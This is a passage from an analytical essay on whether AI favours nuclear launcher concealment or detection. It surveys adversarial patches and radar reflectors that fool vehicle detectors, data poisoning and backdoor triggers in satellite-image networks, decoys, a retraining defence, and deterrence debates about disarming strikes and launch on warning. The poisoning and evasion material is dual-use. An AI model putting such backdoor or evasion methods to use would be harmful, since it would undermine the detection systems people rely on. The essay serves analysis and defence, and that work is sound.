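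The printed patterns were less effective, and their effect varied widely. Woo and Lee cite an experiment by Du and colleagues (2022), who filmed cars from a building about 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres. With a pattern on the roof, the detector's confidence fell to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level in a side street. In a car park it fell to 21 per cent in one test and only to 75 per cent in another. Patterns laid on the ground around a car worked best in the digital pictures, but in the street they were less effective than the roof patterns.

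A newer experiment is more discouraging for the hider. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) tested patterns limited to colours that the researchers' own printer could produce, and compared each with an ordinary decal of the same size. In simulated drone pictures, the designed pattern made four vehicle detectors miss at most 2.6 per cent more of the vehicles than the ordinary decal did. It worked better on programs that label every pixel as vehicle, road or something else, but its advantage over the ordinary decal ranged from under 2 percentage points on one such program to about 60 on another. A hider who does not know which program the enemy uses could not predict how well the pattern would work.

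The camera's angle and height mattered just as much. Against one of the pixel-labelling programs, the pattern succeeded 29 per cent of the time when the camera was within ten degrees of straight overhead, and never when the camera was more than 60 degrees away. With the camera nearly overhead, the success rate fell from 69 per cent at heights below 30 metres to 4 per cent above 50 metres.

Shrestha and colleagues then printed the pattern, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances that imitated the simulated heights. None of the 21 usable attempts worked. With so few attempts, the result is compatible with the 12 per cent success rate they had found in simulation, because even a true rate of 13 per cent would produce 21 failures in a row about one time in twenty. The result does rule out a pattern that usually works under those conditions.

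Another of their tests helps to explain why the printed patterns are so weak. When they designed a new pattern for each picture, it succeeded on all 24 pictures they tried, but a single printable pattern meant for every vehicle and angle succeeded on only 42 per cent of them. A launcher's crew would have to use the single pattern, because it has to paint the vehicle before it knows what picture the satellite will take.

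Patterns of this kind seem more useful against low-flying drones than against satellites, whose images show less detail. In the simulation, a pattern two metres wide was about 36 pixels across. In a satellite image with half-metre pixels, it would be four pixels across, which leaves little room for a design. A launcher could carry a longer pattern, but it is only about three metres wide.

### Radar images

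Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) should be a good target for deception because people find its images hard to read and depend more on software. A vehicle could also carry something that looks odd to a passer-by but not to a radar analyst.

Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated the effect of adding small metal reflectors to military vehicles in a standard collection of American radar images. When software chose an arrangement meant to work from any direction, the recognition program misidentified the vehicle in 69 per cent of the images it had previously got right. Reflectors placed at random caused errors in only 7 per cent, so the effect depended on where they were placed. An arrangement designed against one program sometimes worked well on others, but one of the five programs was much more resistant than the rest.

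Those figures come entirely from simulation, and Lemeire and colleagues write that nobody has yet physically demonstrated this kind of attack on a SAR system. Their method also suits parked vehicles better than mobile ones, because the reflectors need new positions when the vehicle moves relative to its surroundings. A program that misidentifies a vehicle has still detected it. Misidentification may be enough to disguise a launcher as a lorry in traffic, but a launcher alone in a forest would still attract attention.

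Jamming could remove part of the echo instead. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) slightly darkened ships in 100 radar images, as a carefully shaped jamming signal might. The detector then missed 41 per cent of the ships, up from 4 per cent, and false alarms rose from about one in every 23 images to one per image. The altered images also fooled other versions of the detector. However, Zhang and colleagues edited digital files and knew exactly where each ship was. A real jammer would have to match the signal of a satellite passing overhead.

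### Corrupting the data

Jingjie He (2025), in *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix*, lists four threats to the AI analysis of satellite images that arms-control inspectors and others increasingly want to use. Model evasion is the kind of trick described so far. Data poisoning causes errors by putting misleading examples into the detector's training pictures. Data inference works out what those pictures contained, and model extraction copies the detector by studying its outputs. A hider with a copy could test camouflage against it in private, with much less guesswork about the enemy's program.

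Poisoning can leave a backdoor in a network, which then works normally until a particular mark appears in the picture. The detector would miss a launcher with that mark on its roof, and ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal the problem. Researchers have studied backdoors in satellite-image networks since at least 2022, according to the references in Jingjie He's *The emerging AI battlespace* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2026). To plant a backdoor, an opponent would need a spy, a hacked supplier or a public data set that the searcher carelessly used.

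The owner of a missile force can more easily influence the training data without access to anyone's computers, because it decides what foreign satellites can photograph in peacetime. If every launcher on exercise carries the same canvas cover, a network may learn to identify launchers by the cover, which crews can then remove in a war. The searcher can reduce this risk by training the network on many kinds of pictures.

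Jamming corrupts the data at the sensor and may already be in use. The 2026 article's references include two reports from November 2023 of electromagnetic interference around Russian-occupied Crimea. Forged satellite pictures are more likely to mislead the public than a military that receives pictures directly from its own satellites. ISS Tracker's *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?* quotes the geographer Bo Zhao, who says that AI-made or altered "satellite" images circulated during recent events involving Iran. Frank Backes, a former head of the radar satellite company Capella Space, says in the same article that forgeries are not yet common.

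### China's preparations

China's armed forces treat an enemy's AI as a set of targets. Singer and Graham describe a May 2025 article in the military newspaper *PLA Daily* that argued for attacking data, algorithms and computing power at the same time. Attacks on data use coatings and emitters to give one vehicle the radar, heat and engine vibration signatures of another. Attacks on algorithms use inputs designed to exploit a program's weak points. To reduce the enemy's computing power, Chinese forces could bomb data centres, hack them or flood the battlefield with electronic noise that uses up processing time.

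In a night exercise at the Zhurihe training ground in the Gobi Desert, the commander of a Chinese "Red" force scattered decoy guns across the range, along with "professional stand-ins" that imitated the signals of real units. The opposing "Blue" force, which had AI to help it choose targets, fired at them and appeared to destroy the Red artillery. By then Blue had given away its own positions, and it lost more than half its fire units. This account comes from the winning commander, and it does not show how many of the mistakes were the software's and how many were the officers'.

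Chinese companies sell equipment for each part of the plan. Singer and Graham list multispectral camouflage from Huaqin Technology, inflatable radar vehicles with remotely controlled moving parts from JX Gauss, and electronics that generate false targets from Chengdu M&S. RealAI sells software that automatically searches for inputs that fool a model. A customer can use it to fix its own detector or to learn how to attack another's. Sales brochures don't show whether these products work, and none of them has a published record against a foreign military's AI.

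The Chinese military also expects adversaries to try to deceive it. In 2023 one of its drone regiments began mixing real and false targets in training. *PLA Daily* warned in April 2025 that commanders could become dependent on AI, and recommended exercises in which they practise overruling its bad advice.

### Decoys in Ukraine

In August 2022, Ukrainian officials told the *Washington Post* that wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles in a few weeks, after Russian drones spotted the copies and passed on their positions. Ukraine then ordered more. The count came from the side that built the decoys, and nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many copies the Russians ignored. The episode also shows that decoys can fool people watching drone video, which is not quite the same as fooling an AI system.

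Russia has protected its aircraft in ways that seem aimed more at software than at human analysts. In 2023, satellite pictures showed car tyres covering the wings of some of its bombers. A technology official at US Central Command said the next year that the tyres made it hard for many image-recognition programs to recognise the aircraft. A human analyst can still recognise a bomber covered in tyres. Retraining the programs on pictures of such bombers would probably fix this, at least until Russia changed the covering.

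Russia has also built decoys that did not fool observers for long. In August 2024, after the Russian submarine *Rostov-on-Don* was sunk, satellite images exposed a wooden decoy submarine, according to a news report that Robitaille cites.

Painted wooden decoys are no longer enough when the other side has heat cameras, radar and radio receivers. In 2014 Russian forces located two Ukrainian battalions near Zelenopillya by their radio signals and destroyed them. Wooden lorries that emitted no signals would not have diverted that attack. Manufacturers have responded with decoys that imitate real equipment in several bands of the spectrum. Inflatech makes a copy of the American M270 rocket launcher with synthetic silk and built-in heaters to resemble the original on radar and in infrared.

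### What it costs to build a detector that is harder to fool

Retraining a detector to recognise a new disguise takes examples, and the United States makes some of its own. Defence Blog's *U.S. Marines train to detect and defeat S-300 during drills* describes full-size copies of Russian and Chinese air-defence systems at an exercise in Nevada in November 2025. The copies had the desert camouflage usually associated with Iranian forces, and they imitated the originals' appearance and their radar and radio signals. How closely such copies match the real systems depends on the quality of the intelligence used to build them.

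Adding sensors makes deception harder because a disguise that works in visible light may fail in infrared. But the searcher must buy and carry the extra sensors and align their images. When Wang, Lin and colleagues removed the step that corrected for scale differences between their three cameras, the system's average precision fell from 83 to 26. An opponent might be able to cause a similar failure. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) presents an attack on combined visible and infrared detectors through what its subtitle calls "object-level misalignment", and *MEC-Patch* (2026) attacks the same combination by exploiting differences in how materials give off heat.

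Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. They cover different parts of the picture in turn and check whether the program's answer changes, which should happen when they cover a patch that was causing a mistake. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) improved a method of this type by training the network on partly covered pictures. The improved method guaranteed that no patch of the tested size could change a correct answer for 54 to 60 per cent of the test pictures, depending on the network. The original method could guarantee this for less than 5 per cent.

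The improved method must run the network 666 times on each picture. If one run took 16 milliseconds, a picture would take nearly 11 seconds, and a satellite scene divided into 10,000 small pictures would take one processor about 30 hours. A thousand processors could finish in under two minutes, so a rich state could avoid the delay by buying more of them. The larger difficulty is that finding a launcher in a landscape is much harder than naming a traffic sign that fills the picture, so nobody should expect the same guarantee to carry over.

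Change detection, which compares old and new pictures and works well at garrisons, doesn't need to identify objects, so a vehicle with a deceptive pattern on its roof still registers as a change. The method is much less useful on a busy road, where the scene changes constantly, and snow, shadows and new leaves all cause false alarms. Crews can also defeat it cheaply by leaving nets up all year, even when nothing is under them.

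People are good at spotting some of the tricks that fool programs. An analyst would wonder why a lorry had a strange coloured square on its roof, and could also use information from outside the picture. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) recounts how analysts at the Federation of American Scientists and elsewhere followed China's nuclear forces for years through clues in Chinese state media. One video helped them find missile silos under inflatable domes.

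But analysts usually check only what the detector has flagged, so they don't see the launchers it missed. In the earlier example, the detector misses five of 100 launchers among 5 million other vehicles. If 100 analysts checked a random 1 per cent of the vehicles it did not flag, spending a minute on each vehicle, they would need more than eight hours and have about a 5 per cent chance of finding any of the five.

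Automation may remove even this check. The Star's *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance* (2026) describes a Chinese military university's system in which a language model divides up a request and passes the parts to specialised programs. To analyse a port, the model can have one program find the ships, another classify them and another predict traffic. The system flags ship activity without human intervention. If the ship-finding program misses a disguised vessel, the others work from an incomplete list, and the final report may still look sound.

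### One detector, one countermeasure and one better detector, 2018–2026

Published research on finding cars from the air includes a complete cycle of detector, countermeasure and response. The detector, YOLOv3, is a widely used program released in 2018 that researchers later trained on overhead pictures of cars. In 2022, Du and colleagues showed that printed patterns on car roofs could sharply lower the detector's confidence outdoors. In August 2026, Wang, Lau and colleagues, in *ARMOR*, published a better way to train the detector.

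The researchers had only 780 labelled training pictures from the street they wanted to watch. Most researchers use huge collections, which are less like what a military with few images of a rival's launchers would have. They blacked out everything except the cars so the network could not rely on the background, and put patches of random colours on the cars to teach it to ignore them. Finally, they mixed the ordinary pictures back in, because a network trained only on blacked-out ones tended to report cars wherever it saw scenery.

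The table shows the detector's average confidence that a car was present. It normally reports a car when its confidence is above 0.5.

| Test | Original detector | Retrained on local pictures | Retrained with ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Printed pattern designed against the original | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Digital pattern designed against the detector in that column | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
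| No pattern, blurred by motion | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Printed pattern, blurred by motion | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

After ordinary retraining, the old printed pattern still hid most cars from the detector. ARMOR made them detectable again, but it made detection slightly worse in clear pictures and much worse in blurred ones, where confidence on cars without any pattern fell to 0.65. A searcher that expected few disguises and a lot of blur might reasonably prefer the detector that is easier to fool but handles blur better.

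The four years between the printed pattern and this defence are probably a poor guide to how fast two militaries would respond to each other. The university researchers were under no pressure from an enemy, and a state that lost sight of a rival's launchers would put far more people on the problem. Wang, Lau and colleagues also designed several patterns against their own improved detector, but tested them only in digital images. The most effective pattern lowered the detector's confidence to 0.48, just under the level at which it reports a car.

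## Does AI favour the side that hides or the side that seeks?

AI is improving both detection and concealment, and specialists disagree about which will gain more. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, contrasts two views. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have argued that the prospect of a rival's superintelligent AI could open windows of opportunity for a disarming strike. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI may help deception more than detection, and so leave nuclear deterrence in place.

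### Why deceiving may be easier

As early as 1996, General Ronald Fogelman, the head of the US Air Force, predicted that in the first quarter of the new century it would become possible to find and track anything that moved on the Earth's surface. That period is over, and mobile launchers can still hide. Lin (2025) recalls the prediction in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of Geist's 2023 book on AI and nuclear war.

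The hider starts with better information. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, point out that a state has complete data on its own forces, so it can build an accurate computer model of them and work out how to disguise them. The searcher has to build its model from noisy, incomplete and possibly false data. Lin adds that the hider can test its countermeasures in advance, while the searcher has to plan without knowing which ones it will meet.

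Deception has not dominated warfare so far, partly because armies have planned it haphazardly. Geist and Blumenthal cite an account in which British deception planners in the Second World War worked much like students preparing a hoax. Commanders have also been reluctant to spare troops and equipment for deception, which is worse than useless if the enemy sees through it.

AI could make planning deception systematic. Geist and Blumenthal call software that does this a "fog of war machine", and RAND's 2026 study of four military competitions develops the idea. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the study's version would direct decoys, time movements to avoid satellites, generate fake radio traffic and sometimes reveal real forces on purpose. For example, if a brigade had to move ten launchers in one night, the software could schedule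 the moves between satellite passes and send 40 decoys along other roads. It might also let a satellite photograph one real launcher in a place that made the decoys more believable.

Deception can work even if the searcher sees every vehicle. Karadeniz (2025), in a review of *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, explains Geist's idea of "engineered multistability", in which a hider arranges a scene so that the evidence fits several reasonable interpretations and nobody can quickly rule any of them out.

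Suppose a state has 100 launchers and 1,000 decoys that look the same to every sensor the searcher has. Each object has a 1 in 11 chance of being a launcher, and no program can improve on those odds because the data don't distinguish launchers from decoys. Geist said in an interview published by KBIA (2023), an American public radio station, that a more powerful computer cannot make up for information its owner lacks.

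Even an imperfect clue would help the searcher a great deal. Suppose there are ten decoys for every launcher, and a certain heat pattern is 20 times more common among launchers than among decoys. An object that shows the pattern then has a 2 in 3 chance of being real. AI might discover a clue that no analyst had noticed, but the hider could use similar software to find it first and remove it. This is why Geist thinks the techniques that might reveal a hidden submarine are also the best tools for keeping it hidden.

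Little direct evidence exists on how well software detects deliberate deception. *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) describes an early experiment in which a team playing the enemy tried nine feints. The software caught four and the human staff caught three, even though the enemy had no hidden forces. Current software would probably do better, but an enemy could now also use AI to plan its feints.

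Planning is hard for the hider too. *The Partially Observable Games We Play for Cyber Deception* (2018) treats deception on computer networks as a game in which the deceiver knows the real network and the intruder does not. Such games are generally too complex to solve exactly, so a hider cannot expect to compute the best deception. A mediocre plan could still deter an attack if it leaves ten launchers undiscovered.

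Burdette reports that RAND's study recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI in deception. Geist helped write the study, so its agreement with his book is not independent support. Some catalogues list the study under Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026).

### How hard the searcher's calculation is

Geist also argues that combining the data may take too long even when the data are good. Suppose one satellite photographs ten similar lorries on a road and another photographs ten lorries there an hour later. There are about 3.6 million ways to match the first ten to the second ten, but a standard algorithm finds the best match quickly without trying them all. A third picture raises the number of possible matches to about 13 trillion, and no known algorithm is guaranteed to find the best one quickly.

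According to ScienceBlog, RAND's study classes information fusion as NP-hard, the computer science term for problems of this difficulty. An extra sensor can therefore hurt as well as help, because it rules out some false interpretations of the scene but also gives the software more data to reconcile before the launchers move again.

Lin admires Geist's argument but points out two ways around it. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and the situations a commander meets may be much easier. Finding an approximate answer also often takes far less computing than finding an exact one. A hider can try to create the worst case by having launchers drive among similar lorries and change places in tunnels, but this takes real vehicles and crews. Approximate answers are more useful for conventional war than for a disarming strike, where a small error could leave a missile intact.

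The claim that such calculations must be slow also assumes that NP-hard problems have no fast general solution, which nobody has proved. Geist's argument about missing and false information is stronger than his argument about computing time, because it holds however fast the software runs.

### Finding every weapon at once

Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They accept that AI could make launchers and submarines easier to find. But an attacker would have to destroy hundreds of targets on land, in the air and at sea at once, and they think no state would risk this unless it was almost certain of success.

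If the attacker finds each weapon independently with probability p, the probability of finding all n weapons is pⁿ. The table assumes the attacker destroys everything it finds.

| Chance of finding each weapon | Average number missed out of 100 | Chance of finding all 100 | Chance of finding all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 82% |
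| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% | 98% |

A searcher that improves its detection rate from 95 to 99 per cent cuts its misses by four-fifths, but it would still miss at least one of 100 weapons nearly two times in three. The last column shows that a hider gains a lot by doubling its force when detection is mediocre, but little when detection is nearly perfect.

In practice, the chances of finding each launcher are not independent, and this matters more than the exact percentages. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the hider has a new kind of cover that makes the searcher's software miss half the launchers. Without that cover, the software finds each launcher 99.9 per cent of the time. Its average success rate is still about 95 per cent, but the chance of finding all 100 launchers is about 81 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent if the chances were independent. If the hider does have the cover,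 about 50 launchers survive.

A breakthrough by the searcher can have the same effect. If a program learned to recognise a feature shared by every launcher, or a spy obtained the whole force's movement plan, all the launchers could become visible at once. The simple calculation therefore probably underestimates the attacker's chance of complete success, and it obscures the possibility of a catastrophic failure.

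Shared failures also limit how confident a government can be. If it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the hider has an effective trick it doesn't know about, it cannot be more than 90 per cent sure of success, however good its sensors are. On 80,000 Hours, Lalwani doubted that a president would simply believe a claim that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

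Testing could reduce that doubt, but not by enough. To be 95 per cent confident that its software misses no more than one weapon in 1,000, a searcher would need about 3,000 independent tests in a row without a miss. Practising on a rival's launchers in peacetime would not test the software against wartime concealment, and nobody can rehearse the whole strike.

Missile defence could make near-perfect detection unnecessary. Suppose an attacker finds 95 of every 100 weapons, each surviving weapon carries one warhead, and the attacker's defences stop 90 per cent of those warheads. Each weapon then has only a 0.5 per cent chance of getting through, and the chance that none does rises from 0.6 per cent without defences to 61 per cent with them. No defence of this quality exists against a large nuclear power. Still, a state might be able to combine good detection with good interceptors long before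 either was good enough alone.

Some strategists also reject the idea that an attacker must find everything. Winter-Levy contrasts the common academic view that losing even a few cities would make any victory meaningless with the "damage limitation" approach that has long been US policy. Its supporters see an enormous difference between losing two American cities and losing 20, so they would consider finding 95 per cent of an enemy's weapons very valuable even though it would almost never disarm the enemy completely. Better sensors cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about how much damage leaders would accept.

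### Pimpale's case for the seeker

Govind Pimpale (who blogs as pimpale) of the Foundation for American Innovation, a research institute, accepts that a disarming strike is out of reach today. He thinks the obstacles have always been mainly financial, and that a large AI lead could remove them by the mid-2030s.

His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio between missiles and the interceptors that stop them. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million. A state that buys 100 more missiles spends $100 million and forces its rival to spend $1 billion. If AI reduced the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while missiles stayed at $1 million, the rival could stop the same 100 missiles for $10 million.

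The example assumes one interceptor per missile. In his longer post, pimpale says that current American interceptors succeed 55 per cent of the time. At that rate, and if misses were independent, the defence would need six interceptors to stop one missile with 99 per cent confidence. At his lower price, six would cost $600,000, so defence would still be cheaper than attack. If the missile also released ten decoys that the defence could not tell from its warhead, the cost would rise to $6.6 million and attack would again be cheaper.

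Pimpale looked at the accounts of two rocket companies to see how much AI could save. Research and development took 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales took 21 to 22 per cent. He thinks AI could do most of this work. The companies spent the remaining 31 to 51 per cent on making and launching the rockets.

If AI made research and administration free but left production costs unchanged, a rocket would still cost between a third and a half of what it does now. Pimpale expects the cost to fall to a tenth, so production costs would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent. He argues that suppliers' prices also include a lot of engineering. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. The argument is good for specialised electronics but weaker for steel, fuel and concrete.

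RAND's study gives him some support, because it also predicts that AI will make hardware cheaper. It estimates that a robotic fighter would cost 4.7 times less than China's crewed J-20, partly because a robot needs no cockpit, ejection seat or pilot training. The same savings could help a searcher buy many more surveillance drones or a hider build self-driving decoys.

Pimpale's most ambitious proposal is a network of 100,000 interceptors in orbit for about $20 billion. He assumes each interceptor weighs a tonne and costs $100,000 to build, and that launching it costs $100 a kilogram. SpaceX currently charges about $1,600 a kilogram for launches on its Falcon 9 rocket. At that price, launching the network would cost $160 billion. If each interceptor also cost about $1 million to build, as 1980s estimates suggest after adjusting for inflation, the total would be about $260 billion. The United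 States could perhaps still afford this, but a rival would have more time to respond while Washington raised the money.

Several missiles fired from the same place are harder for this network to stop. Interceptors circle the Earth, so only a few are close enough when a missile takes off, and each can be used only once. Pimpale estimates that if 10,000 interceptors can stop one missile, stopping ten from the same place takes 100,000. Even at his low prices, each extra missile in a salvo would require another $2 billion of interceptors. If a submarine-launched missile cost $50 million, the defender would still have to spend 40 times as much as the attacker for each missile added. The number of launch tubes on the submarine limits the size of the salvo, and the network would do much better against missiles fired from scattered places.

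Pimpale's argument also depends on the leading state alone having cheaper engineering. He put the American lead over China in AI at about seven months, and estimated that turning a sufficient lead into a disarming capability would take two to five years. A rival only seven months behind would have equally cheap engineering well before the leader had finished. But he expects the gap to grow, because better AI speeds up AI research and laboratories may guard their secrets more closely.

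His timetable for software may be too slow. He expected that in the early 2030s AI would handle software tasks lasting several days, but by late 2026 the best models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. There is much less evidence that factories, flight tests and launches will speed up as quickly.

### Windows of vulnerability

Defenders of nuclear deterrence often reply that states will adapt, as they have for 80 years. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that this depends on whether a state can turn progress in AI into a military advantage faster than its rivals can protect their weapons. If it can, some of those weapons will be exposed for a period, which strategists call a window of vulnerability. American tracking of Soviet submarines opened such a window in the 1960s.

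Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, think scientific progress is already starting to outpace weapons development. They work or have worked at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons design laboratory. They argue that defence planners have long assumed science would move slowly enough for weapons to keep up. As a counterexample, they cite a weather program that runs 45,000 times faster than conventional simulation. Hardware improvements alone would have taken until about 2045 to produce that gain.

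The table compares how quickly each side can get what it needs. The times for software and decoys are rough judgements. The submarine figure comes from the schedule of the first American Columbia-class boat, which Generous and colleagues give as 2020 to 2031.

| Project | Whom it mainly helps | Time before it is useful | Can a rival see it coming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better detection software | Seeker | Weeks to months, plus testing | Hardly at all |
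| Large radar satellite network | Seeker | Several years, perhaps 2 to 5 with a large AI lead | Yes, from the launches |
| Decoys, netting and new driving routines | Hider | Days to about a year | Partly |
| New class of missile submarine | Hider | At least 11 years | Yes |

Being able to respond quickly helps a hider only if it knows that the seeker's capabilities have changed. Decoys are much quicker to build than satellites, so a hider that sees a satellite network going up should usually have time to respond. But Winter-Levy points out that a state could, without any visible sign, improve the software that reads its existing pictures.

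The examples below count months from the start of the searcher's project.

| Searcher's project and hider's response | Searcher ready | Hider notices | Response takes | Response ready | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret software, answered by new routines | 6 | 12 | 3 | 15 | 9 months |
| Satellites, answered by decoys | 36 | 6 | 12 | 18 | none |
| Satellites built three times faster, answered by decoys | 12 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 6 months |
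| Satellites, answered by a new class of submarine | 36 | 6 | 132 | 138 | 102 months |

Faster AI progress can open a window of vulnerability even when the hider notices early and responds sensibly, as in the third row. It can also help the hider respond faster. A hider does not need the world's best AI to plan decoys or change its driving routines, and many of its best measures need no AI at all. Submarines are different because welding, sea trials and crew training take years, so a state that depends on them needs a margin of safety before the threat appears.

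Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect political and institutional delays to remain even if AI advances overnight. A military would have to test the new system, train people to use it, rewrite its war plans and persuade its leaders to trust it. The hiding state's bureaucracy may also be slow to accept that its launchers are visible. But that state can order its crews to spread out on a suspicion, whereas the attacker needs near-certainty before it strikes.

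States have also passed up apparent opportunities to strike first. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but did not attack the Soviet Union. In 1983, according to pimpale, a secret American study found that under generous assumptions the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos, at a time when the US Navy could also track most Soviet missile submarines. The United States did not attack then either. These two cases suggest that leaders need much more than a favourable calculation to act, but they are too few to show that leaders would always hold back, especially if they expected war anyway.

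### Physics, cost and speed

The two sides disagree least about physics. Pimpale says that expense, rather than physical impossibility, has been the barrier to a disarming strike, while Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress how noise and seawater limit any sensor. Physical limits help the hider most at sea. On land, radar can already see launchers on open roads, so the argument is mostly about how many satellites a state can afford and whether its software can tell launchers from decoys.

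The disagreement about cost is wider. Pimpale has shown that AI could plausibly make aerospace hardware a few times cheaper, but a tenfold reduction is still a forecast. Even a tenfold reduction would not settle which side AI favours if each new decoy cost the hider far less than it cost the searcher to check or destroy it.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani come closest to agreeing with pimpale about speed. They think deterrence will probably survive gradual progress, but they accept that a sudden jump in AI could change that. pimpale thinks a fast-moving attacker would win, but he concedes that defenders could build decoys and tunnels relatively quickly. How long an attacker's advantage lasts may therefore depend largely on when the defender learns about it, and a secret improvement in software could go unnoticed for years.

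## What do states do when hiding no longer seems enough?

A state that no longer trusts its camouflage can preserve its second-strike capability in other ways. It can build more launchers than an enemy could destroy, keep its forces on higher alert, or fire before an attack lands. It can also blind the satellites looking for its launchers, or arrange for retaliation to go ahead even if its leaders are dead. Each of these makes a disarming strike harder but also gives the rival something new to fear.

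| Response | What it protects | Danger it adds | How it may look to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| More warheads and launchers | A minimum number of survivors | Cost, and more weapons to guard | A force big enough to strike first |
| Higher alert | Weapons that a surprise attack would catch at base | Accidents and tired crews | Preparation for an attack |
| Launch on warning | Missiles in places the enemy knows | A war that starts with a false alarm | A reason to blind the warning sensors first |
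| Attacks on satellites | Launchers that would otherwise be in view | Damage to satellites that also give nuclear warning | The first move of a larger attack |
| Automated or delegated launch | Retaliation after leaders are dead or cut off | Launch through error, hacking or disobedience | A threat that nobody may be able to call off |

### How many launchers are enough?

If a government wants 20 launchers to survive an attack, the total it needs depends on what share its rival can find and destroy.

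| Rival's assumed success rate | Launchers needed for 20 to survive | Survivors if the true rate is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 20 |
| 80% | 100 | 40 |
| 90% | 200 | 80 |
| 95% | 400 | 160 |
| 99% | 2,000 | 800 |

The calculation is easy, but the government does not know which row applies. Cold War planners could start from how many warheads the other side had and how accurate they were. Now the answer also depends on software that the rival keeps secret and may improve next month. Nimra Javed, a researcher on emerging technologies, argues in *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition* (Australian Institute of International Affairs) that states therefore cannot decide how many warheads, launchers or decoys are enough.

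Decoys have the same problem. If an attacker can hit 500 objects, a state with 100 launchers needs 525 perfect decoys for 20 launchers to survive on average. The state needs 1,050 decoys if the attacker's software recognises half of them as fakes, and 5,250 if it recognises nine in ten.

A cautious government that wants 20 launchers to survive an attack might assume that the rival would destroy 95 per cent of them, and so build 400. If the rival could destroy only 60 per cent, 160 would survive, eight times as many as the government wanted. The rival can count the launchers but doesn't know the assumption that led the government to build so many, so it may well conclude that the government wants more than the ability to retaliate.

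Javed expects small nuclear powers to feel this pressure most. If a rival's chance of destroying each launcher rises from 80 to 95 per cent, a state with 400 launchers can expect 20 to survive instead of 80. A state with 50 can expect two or three to survive instead of ten, and if each launcher's survival is independent of the others, it has about a 1 in 13 chance of losing them all.

Better detection can make the searcher buy more weapons too, because a longer list of targets is little use without missiles to hit them. The United States struck 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its 2026 war with Iran, according to White House figures that Javed cites, and the navy later asked for a 1,200 per cent increase in production of Tomahawk cruise missiles. She accepts that there is no evidence that AI caused the extra demand, and a long war uses up missiles however the military chooses its targets.

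### Alert and launch on warning

A government can raise its alert level in hours or days, whereas building 300 new launchers takes years. On higher alert, crews drive more launchers out of their garrisons, submarines go to sea and bombers prepare to take off. The rival's satellites show the launchers leaving but not whether their crews are escaping an attack or preparing one. The rival may also be tempted to strike before the launchers scatter, which gives the hider reason to send them out even earlier.

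Launch on warning makes finding launchers almost pointless, because an enemy gains nothing by hitting one whose missile has already gone. But it adds the danger of starting a nuclear war by mistake. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly decided that the system had malfunctioned and did not report an attack.

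Real attacks are so rare that even a good warning system produces mostly false alarms. Suppose leaders think there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack on a tense day. Their system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm one day in 1,000. If the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is only about 9 per cent. If AI cut false alarms to one day in 10,000, that chance would rise to about 50 per cent, still far too low to justify firing nuclear missiles. Confirmation by radar could raise it further, but ground radar detects a missile later than a satellite does, so waiting for it leaves less time to decide.

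*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways AI could cut false alarms. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare a heat signal with those of known launches or recognise a faulty sensor. Agahi also warns that a program may correctly detect a launch without understanding the political situation, which officers often rely on to judge whether the launch is an attack.

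In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) notes that developers have to train such a program on simulated nuclear attacks because they can't use real ones, which makes errors more likely when something unexpected happens. Michael Horowitz is a political scientist who worked on emerging military capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024. He thinks AI could also push states towards launch on warning indirectly, by making conventional war so fast that leaders fear they would lose before they could decide anything. But faster recognition of a launch could give them back some of that time.

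### Blinding the satellites

A state that cannot hide from satellites may try to jam or destroy them. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites China's anti-satellite launch in 2007 and India's in 2019 as signs of the risk to space-based surveillance. The risk is greater when the same satellites warn of both conventional and nuclear attacks, because if one stops working, its owner has to consider that a nuclear attack may be next.

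Attacking the searcher's satellites to protect the launchers could also give the searcher a strong reason to fire at once, if it was considering a strike. Just after its satellites fail, it still knows where the launchers were a minute ago, but that information soon goes out of date as the crews drive away.

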